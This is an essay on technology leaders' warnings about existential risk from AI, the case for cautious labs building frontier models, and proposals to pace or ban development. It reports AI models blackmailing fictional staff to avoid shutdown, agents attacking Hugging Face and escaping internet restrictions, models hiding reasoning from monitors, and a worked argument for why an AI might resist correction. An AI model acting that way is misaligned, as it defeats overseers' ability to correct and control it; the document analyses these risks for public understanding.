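# Technology leaders' warnings about artificial intelligence and the case for putting existential risk first

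## What technology leaders fear from AI, and how the fear spread

Since 2014, a number of technology leaders (founders, chief executives, chief scientists and major funders of technology companies) have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. Elon Musk was among the first, and Bill Gates agreed with him a few months later. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These three companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models of their time, so several of the people giving the warning also build the technology.

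### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. The definition does cover a worldwide dictatorship that no later generation could overthrow, even if nobody died.

Most of the warnings concern machines that do not exist yet. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a less precise term for AI that matches people across most such tasks. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" for a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought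 then that such a system could be one or two years away but could also take considerably longer.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because developers shape a modern model's behaviour through an automatic procedure rather than writing it out line by line. The procedure gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the model toward outputs that score well, and developers then study the result. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that AI is "grown more than designed", in a passage that appears in The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’*. He defines alignment a little more broadly, as getting the AI to try to do the right thing by human standards, which would rule out obeying a user who intends harm.

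Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Poor alignment remains a more or less ordinary engineering problem as long as the operators can notice a fault and retrain the system or switch it off.

Recursive self-improvement is a repeating loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. It worries people because it would leave them less time to find and fix faults between model generations. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that the process was starting across the industry. Two months later, Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reported that no AI system had yet developed its own successor without people.

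### Three dangers

According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), AI executives warned the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026 about systems that escape human control, biological weapons, and power in too few hands. These dangers differ in who does the harm.

In a loss of control, the AI system itself causes the harm. Amodei asks his readers to imagine advising a government on a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, that appears around 2027. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He takes little comfort from its citizens' lack of bodies, since they could operate existing robots, design new ones, or direct people who never meet them. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expressing the same fear to the Security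 Council: "We could lose control of the future to AI."

In misuse, the AI obeys a user who wants to kill. Amodei argues that the world has had some protection because few people have both the motive and the ability. Somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. One exception was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but even it lacked the skill to make a contagious agent. A model that could guide an untrained person through each step of making one would give that ability to people who already have the motive. Amodei worries most about biology because an attack could be so destructive and would be so hard to defend against.

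Obedient AI could also concentrate power by helping a government, a company or a small group dominate everyone else. Rulers have so far needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse an order. Pachocki warns of a few people controlling computers that can do work that once took thousands of experts, as Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* reports. Even if nobody died, such domination would count as an existential risk if it could never be undone.

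Other accounts group the risks differently. ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) has only two groups of doomsday scenario, a superintelligence that controls people and an AI used by a rogue state or other bad actors. It therefore counts the seizure of power as misuse. The two are worth separating because a remedy for one can make the other worse. Keeping a dangerous model away from the public makes terrorism harder, but it also leaves fewer people in control of the model. Amodei's own list is longer and includes mass unemployment and the unforeseen effects of very rapid change, which could be severe without being existential.

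### Why a system might resist correction

Misuse and tyranny are familiar from history. A machine that resists its makers is not, and the argument for expecting one goes roughly like this:

1. Developers choose a measure of success that only approximates what they want. Suppose a company trains a system to close as many customer complaints as possible, when what the company really wants is satisfied customers.
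2. The system becomes good at planning toward that measure, and its plans include closing complaints without solving them.
3. The operators notice, and prepare to retrain the system or shut it down.
4. A system that can model its own situation can predict the result. After retraining it would close fewer complaints, and after a shutdown none at all. By the measure it has now, either one is a loss.
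5. Plans that prevent the correction therefore score higher than plans that allow it. The system might hide the fault from its operators, for instance, or copy itself to another computer.

No step requires the system to feel hatred or fear death. The comparison in the last step is arithmetic. Let V be the number of complaints the system would close if nobody intervened, W the number it would close after a correction, p the probability that the operators intervene, and c the number of complaints it would fail to close while preventing them from intervening. If the system accepts correction, it closes (1 − p)V + pW complaints on average. If it prevents correction, it closes V − c. Prevention therefore closes more complaints on average whenever c is smaller than p(V − W). If V is 1,000,000, W is 600,000 and p is one half, this holds when c is below 200,000. A weak system has no way to prevent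 intervention, so its c is effectively infinite. More capable systems have a lower c, which is why people who make this argument expect the worst trouble from future systems.

More time, money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals could all come to seek them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

The argument assumes a system that plans far ahead in pursuit of one fixed measure. Amodei sets out a version of it but does not rely on that assumption. He thinks pessimists have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. His company's research has found that models are psychologically messier than this assumption implies, with a range of humanlike personas picked up from the human writing in their training data. He fears instead that training produces odd behaviour for many reasons, some of which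 will be coherent, persistent and destructive, and that in a capable enough system such behaviour could threaten everyone. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or carry some moral idea to a murderous extreme. He calls this a real risk but rejects the view that first principles make it inevitable or even probable.

AI models have shown small versions of the behaviour in staged laboratory tests. In one that Amodei describes, researchers told Claude, Anthropic's model, that they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from other major developers often did the same. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as Outlook India summarises it, lists loss of control as a possible risk from future systems but says current ones cannot evade monitoring or resist shutdown well enough to cause it.

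### How the worry reached the industry

The idea predates the AI industry. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would at some stage take control. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired in April 2000. He traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake people within decades. Joy wrote about more than AI, grouping genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because each could produce things that copy themselves and each depended more on knowledge than on rare materials. A nuclear weapon takes a large programme and scarce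 raw material, but Joy thought the new technologies would put destruction on that scale within reach of individuals. He proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant giving up some lines of research altogether. Dario Amodei quotes the essay at length in his own discussion of misuse a quarter of a century later.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the fullest case for fearing machines in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Part of his case is about hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while computer chips run through billions of cycles in that time, and anyone with a spare machine can copy software. Bostrom also argued that intelligence and goals vary independently, so a brilliant machine could pursue something worthless, and that most goals would lead a machine to gain resources and avoid interference along the way. He added that a system might cooperate while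 it was weak and turn on people once it was strong, in which case good behaviour during testing would prove little.

Musk, who was running the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest existential threat people faced. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he said, and compared its developers to the man in the story who is sure he can control the demon. He also suggested regulatory oversight, and later complained that governments act too slowly.

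The open letter of January 2015 was much calmer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, drafted it and circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico. More than 150 people signed at first, among them Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the founders of DeepMind, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They said that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and asked for research on how to get those benefits while avoiding the pitfalls. The letter did not focus on extinction. Max Tegmark, the physicist who circulated it, wanted a text that would suit both people who saw superintelligence as an existential risk and people who thought the press had maligned their field. The long-term worry did appear in an accompanying twelve-page list of research topics, which included the question of whether people could still fix a system after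 building it wrong. Funding for such research followed, much of it from Musk.

Later that month Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, answered questions from the public on Reddit. He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which he thought would be good if people managed it well. A few decades after that, he thought, their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He said he agreed with Musk and did not understand "why some people are not concerned".

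In those years the leaders who gave the loudest warnings were mostly not building the most advanced systems. That changed on 30 May 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the 22-word Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Gates signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and two rich funders of work on AI risk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the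 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. The third, Yann LeCun of Meta, had not signed when the statement appeared.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, told Roose that he kept the text short so that people who disagreed about the particular risks or what to do about them could all sign it, and that a list of thirty proposals would have diluted the message. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people had signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but few of them came from the leading labs. The statement did not call for a pause or give a probability or date, so a signatory could think extinction quite unlikely and still agree with all of it. Hendrycks nevertheless called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced such concerns only in private.

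By the autumn of 2026 the heads of frontier labs were saying such things almost routinely. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) recalled a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. Within a week Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development. He cited how fast AI was now helping to build AI, and an incident that summer in which agents being tested at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman agreed, and Musk, whose company xAI competes with both their labs, replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Korea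 Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Amodei telling the Security Council that poorly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he conceded a day later that the leaders of other labs had already said much of it.

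## Leaders who warn of the danger and build the technology

Wang wrote his November warning while running the Meta laboratory that is trying to build superintelligence. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Pachocki and Musk have also said that AI could bring catastrophe, and all of them help to run companies that compete to make it more capable. This can look insincere or reckless to an outsider. The usual answer is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, and that the world is safer if careful people are among the builders.

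### What the six leaders say

Amodei, who has written the most, calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He warns against "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that disaster is certain and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risks. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* sums up his view that democracies must move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies and carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes a passage in which he ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control the datacentres and the expertise and could use their products to brainwash very large numbers of people.

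By September he no longer thought careful work inside each company was enough, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he proposed three steps. First, every frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators employee-like access so that they could check safety practices, report incidents, and examine how the lab trains its models as well as the finished product. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments because the law makes some of these agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

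Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, without stopping training. He fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and give pacing a legal basis.

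Pachocki is gloomier about the technical work. He writes that developers have two main ways to train good behaviour. They can reward it, which works well on average but can fail in situations the training did not cover. Or they can draw out the well-behaved side of what the model has learned from its training text, but further training on very hard tasks can undo this. OpenAI checks the result mainly by reading the reasoning a model writes out while it works. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wants mandatory safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, and hopes labs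 will slow down voluntarily until those exist.

In a brief reply to Amodei's September essay, Altman agreed with pacing, promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, and said his company had been discussing the subject for weeks. On 23 September he and Amodei urged world leaders at the United Nations to work together on governing AI, as Compton and Lachter (2026) report in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*. Hassabis, who also supported Amodei's essay, had suggested in interviews in 2025 that countries set up a joint AGI research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, with a separate body to inspect risky projects.

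Musk had proposed something different in July. He told The Economist that the leading companies should hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and let one another examine new models a week or two before release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). The government would step in only if a company flagged a problem that the developer was not addressing. Musk doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can judge whether a model is fit for release, but says "competitors can keep each other honest".

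He has a point, since rivals have the expertise and a motive to find faults. They also have a motive to delay each other's products, or to go easy on a competitor who does the same for them. Timing is a bigger problem, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test, so a review just before release would have come too late. Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was also outside the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats. Even those six do not show one another unreleased models. In September, after saying Amodei was right, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

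Wang differs from Amodei over whether any of this has to happen. In his post *Superintelligence is Arriving*, he accuses the industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable, as Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. He opposes any "handover" of society to AI. He believes the industry can build technology that gives people more say over their lives, but probably only if it leaves its "default path".

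### The argument for building AI in order to make it safer

None of the six sets out the case step by step, and Wang would object to its first premise. Amodei's November essay comes closest to a full statement, which amounts to this:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not any one cautious lab takes part.
2. The size of the risk depends on who builds it and how.
3. A cautious lab at the frontier can raise the standards of other labs and build defences against dangerous AI.
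4. By taking part, the lab removes more danger than it adds.

If all four premises are true, a cautious lab should build the technology. People who accept the danger but reject this conclusion usually dispute the first premise or the last.

### Whether somebody would build it anyway

The first premise is hard to deny for a single company. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI would still be training models, and so would Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies. Amodei calls the money "the trap" because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, making it very hard for civilisation to restrain. Governments' responses give this view some support. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying in September that America could not pause because China would not. Alberto reports that both Donald Trump and Xi Jinping dismissed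 Amodei's proposal.

The premise is much weaker for the companies as a group. Each races partly because it expects the others to, so the belief that nobody can stop the race helps keep it going. Alberto also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that other companies will struggle to catch up. If he is right, an agreement between these two American firms alone would slow progress at the frontier considerably, at least until someone else caught up.

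Amodei's plan assumes that companies and governments can change the pace of AI development, so he cannot consistently hold that the pace is fixed. He can still hold that somebody will eventually build powerful AI, as long as he accepts that people can choose how soon. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

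Amodei nevertheless calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states, leaving only the benefits and his confidence in safety as reasons to continue. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would still oppose it, in which case his disagreement with people who want to stop is not really about whether AI is inevitable.

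### Whether it matters who builds it

Amodei rejects the idea that developing AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a terrorist can use a model to make a weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how much they can see of its inner workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

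This argument is convincing for misuse, where a careless company can do more harm than a careful one. The attack on Hugging Face also gives it some support on loss of control. Pachocki notes that the agents did not try to trick people into helping them, even while they broke other boundaries. Training therefore had some effect on their behaviour, though much less than OpenAI wanted. But Amodei himself says that similar, milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so a company's caution does not guarantee that it will avoid them.

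The premise is weakest for superintelligence, because if nobody knows how to align it, a careful lab may do no better than a careless one. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, though he thought it was trying its best. Axios reports that he also put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

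Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or why he expects to find out in time if it can't. The promise has some value, because a lab that looks for warning signs is more likely to see them. But a fault that appears only once a system is too capable to correct would give no useful warning, and people worry most about this kind of fault.

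### Standards and defences

Amodei calls a careful lab's influence on its competitors a "race to the top". For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He does not mean that the safe lab should rush to finish before the unsafe ones.

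The embedded evaluators are the clearest public case of this. Anthropic committed to them in September, Altman matched the commitment soon afterwards, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. On 2 December, however, Mowshowitz wrote that the labs were not giving them the full access they had promised, in part because companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also objects more broadly that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better standards, and he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. If he is right, the improvement in standards does not make up for the added racing.

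In a footnote, Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. This concession matters because it implies that a lab could stay a little behind the frontier, accept somewhat less influence, and add much less to the pressure on everyone else.

Pachocki considers defence the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he expects only powerful, aligned AI will be able to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. He says there is now a narrow window for using the best available models to protect critical systems.

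Much of the danger, though, comes from models that the same few companies train. If they all slowed down, the need for new defences would grow more slowly too. The argument for building new models for defence is strongest when the danger comes from developers who would never join an agreement to slow down. Even then, companies would need to justify training new models, not just using today's best ones to repair weak systems. Pachocki accepts part of this, and writes that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

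Safety research is a stronger reason to build frontier models. Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Pachocki adds that advances in alignment have usually been mixed with general advances in AI. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it toward the preferred ones. This method advanced alignment and was also central to the first successful AI assistants. A lab that makes such discoveries therefore tends to make AI more capable and easier to sell. Researchers need access to strong models, but outsiders with access like an employee's could study existing models without training another one.

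### Whether the lab adds more danger than it removes

Amodei acknowledges the difficulty. He writes that a leading company has more power to push the others to improve, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

An invented example shows how easily a cautious lab could either reduce or increase the risk of catastrophe by entering the race. Suppose the risk is 20% if the lab stays out. If it enters, it has a 30% chance of leading, and leading would halve the risk to 10%. This reduces the risk by an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 percentage points. But the lab's entry also gives every rival another reason to hurry. If the faster race adds 4 points, the risk rises to 21%, even if the lab is as careful as its founders say.

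Let R be the risk without the lab, q the lab's chance of leading, h the share of the risk it would remove if it led, and a the risk its entry adds. The lab's entry reduces the overall risk only if a is less than q × h × R, which here is 3 points. On the more generous assumption that the lab would also halve the added risk if it led, the limit rises only to about 3.5 points.

Amodei could fairly object that the example leaves out the race to the top. Suppose the lab's influence makes its rivals a little more careful, which lowers the risk by 2 points in the 70% of cases where one of them leads. This adds 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points to the benefit, bringing it to 4.4. The harm is still 4 points, so entry is narrowly justified.

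Nobody knows the real values. Amodei says that Anthropic's record validates its strategy and that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Such sacrifices are evidence about h, how careful the lab would be if it led. They are weak evidence about a, which depends on how much more slowly OpenAI, Google and the rest would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

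Anyone who thinks they are more careful than their rivals can make the same argument. If three labs enter the race for this reason, each adds to the pressure on the others, and at most one of them can lead. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to self-improving superintelligence and that neither was acting responsibly.

A lab that needs to be at the frontier to have influence also has to do whatever keeps it there. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He also writes that greatly accelerating such research is not the right thing for researchers to do collectively. The two statements are compatible, and together they imply that OpenAI is doing research it would rather the whole field did more slowly.

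### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists the safeguards that the company must add as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is consistent with the first premise, since a company that stops alone may only give the lead to a less careful competitor. It also means that Anthropic has less reason under the policy to stop as the race becomes closer.

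In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, called for a way for labs and governments to jointly slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Quartz, 2026). They loosely modeled the proposal on arms-control agreements covering intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. All the leading labs would have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show that it had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he thought the call to slow down was not genuine and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Amodei's September essay counts against this reading, although his continued rejection of a pause fits it quite well. He also complains that political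 institutions are slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

OpenAI slowed some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned run of such training. It cited the attack and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Under the new rules, the responsible teams were expected to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes.

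The company restarted the large run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later it published two posts, one by Pachocki calling for extreme caution and one reporting its progress in automating research. The pause clearly affected some training, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in the second post that experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August, before the large run restarted.

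OpenAI went further later that month, saying it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions on 20 September. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had since shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Holding back a new model in a close race hurts a company commercially, so this is better evidence of sincerity than any essay. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. Both companies were responding to particular failures or dangerous abilities, though, while Amodei's case for pacing is that companies should slow down before the next failure.

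The companies' lobbying is harder to reconcile with their public statements. Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards and names third-party auditors as one way to enforce them. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused the industry of publicly supporting one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that his example was OpenAI, which had worked in Massachusetts and elsewhere to weaken or block bills that would require outside audits.

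Employees of the frontier labs made a more modest case in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories and stressed that they wanted the means to slow down later and were not calling for a change of pace now. An employee who believed in the race to the top could therefore sign the letter and keep working at a lab. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction create AI above a specified level of capability, and suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation.

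Wang offered less than this. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the main point of his essay but noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it. Common Dreams quotes Fithian as saying that the obvious alternative is to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China to make the halt international. He thinks Wang avoided this option because it would take power away from the industry's leaders.

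The following day, Wang wrote in reply to another critic that Meta was investing more in safety every day. He added that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all labs, including Meta's own, to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve people and customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. If labs followed this proposal, self-improvement would probably come more slowly. But Wang did not say what share counted as a "vast majority" or how outsiders could check. A company with enough computers could also follow the rule and still pursue recursive self-improvement on a very large scale, so Fithian's objection still mostly applies.

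## Leaders and scientists who want development halted or put under public control

Since 2023, well-known figures including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn have supported halting frontier training, as Fithian proposes. Bill Gates shares much of their fear but doubts that anyone will stop the race, so he wants governments to control AI while companies keep building it. Both demands rest on the view that companies cannot manage the danger on their own.

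### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the labs did not act quickly. Musk, Wozniak and Bengio signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *What’s changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago?* (2023), and Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) puts the eventual number of signatories at more than 30,000.

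The leading labs did not pause. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop them, because their executives were in a "race to the bottom". Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter appeared.

The organisers had cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could agree on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California. The example shows that scientists can stop, but those biologists were a fairly small group of academics with little money at stake. It is therefore weak evidence that companies competing for a huge market would do the same.

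The institute's next big statement, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025, had a different target. According to the text that the Future of Life Institute published, the signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold:

1. There is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably.
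2. There is strong public buy-in.

Wozniak signed again, as did Richard Branson, the founder of Virgin, and Stuart Russell. CyberScoop reports that Hinton and Bengio also signed. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would put such a prohibition into law.

Unlike the 2023 letter, the 2025 statement sets no clear threshold or minimum length for a halt, which probably made it easier for people as politically different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon to sign. A working ban would need a threshold, though. Developers may not know in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, so a regulator would have to stop them at some earlier level of capability or computing power.

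The conditions are also demanding, because scientists disagree so much about AI that a consensus could take decades. Supporters can answer that the burden of proof belongs with the builder, as it does for a new drug. Many Americans seem to agree. Futurism's *Steves Unite* cites a poll in which about 64% thought that nobody should build superintelligence until someone could prove it safe or controllable. The Future of Life Institute ran that poll itself, so an independent one would be better evidence.

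In a BBC interview in early December 2026, Tallinn called for a moratorium on all further training of AI models. This is broader than a ban on superintelligence, and he wants it because existing models already help to create more capable ones. People could keep using current models while governments worked on safeguards, according to Albeu's *Anthropic investor calls for AI brakes*. Tallinn warned that humanity could face extinction within a few years if governments failed to act, but the quotation in Hindustan Times' *'Extinction in few years'* omits that condition.

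### Gates's case for public control

In 2023 Gates opposed a pause because he thought it would stop only "the good guys". He has since moved some way toward the people who want one. In his essay *The Turbulent AI Era Is Here*, published on 26 August 2026, he wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI globally. He does not expect one, because he thinks the geopolitical and economic incentives are too strong (Hutchinson, 2026, *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*). He told Axios that he sees "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course (*Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, 2026).

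*Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) lists the main risks in the essay: many jobs will disappear for good, criminals will be able to do more harm, and AI companions could stunt children's development. When interviewers asked about deaths, Gates put bioterrorism first. *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he considers it imminent and ranks it above the longer-term risk of losing control of AI. But he has become less sure that loss of control is distant. He told GeekWire that he used to think of it as a problem for "many years from now", and that experts' doubts about whether they could control future systems had shaken him.

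His claims about biology became stronger within a month. In the essay he wrote that AI "will also make it easier to design a deadly new disease". By late September he was saying AI could already help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions of people. But someone who has designed a pathogen still has to make and spread it, so the size of the present danger depends on how much AI helps with those steps.

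Gates wants mandatory monitoring of any model that can design new molecules, whether the developer sells it or gives it away. In Constantin (2026), *'The most dangerous thing'*, he adds that open models, which anyone can download and alter, should run only on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards are still there. This would require control over computer owners as well as AI developers, since users can remove the monitoring from a downloaded copy. But Gates also complains that Anthropic's filters are so strict that people with questions about cancer get a weaker model.

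He is critical of the voluntary testing that the White House arranged with AI companies. He asked GeekWire what threshold the testers were looking for, and what would happen to a model that crossed it. These are good questions, and they also apply to his own proposal. He has said which models he would monitor, but not yet what result should keep one off the market.

His other proposals are mostly about managing the transition. In the extracts published as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), he gives first priority to new national bodies that work across government departments and a global organisation that would borrow from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. He would also tax robots and AI tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and companies bill for. Employers now pay payroll tax on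 wages but can usually deduct the cost of a robot, which encourages them to replace workers. He would keep some work, such as telling a patient about an incurable disease, "Human Reserved" even where machines could do it. He admits he does not know who should choose these jobs or how to stop companies from evading the rule.

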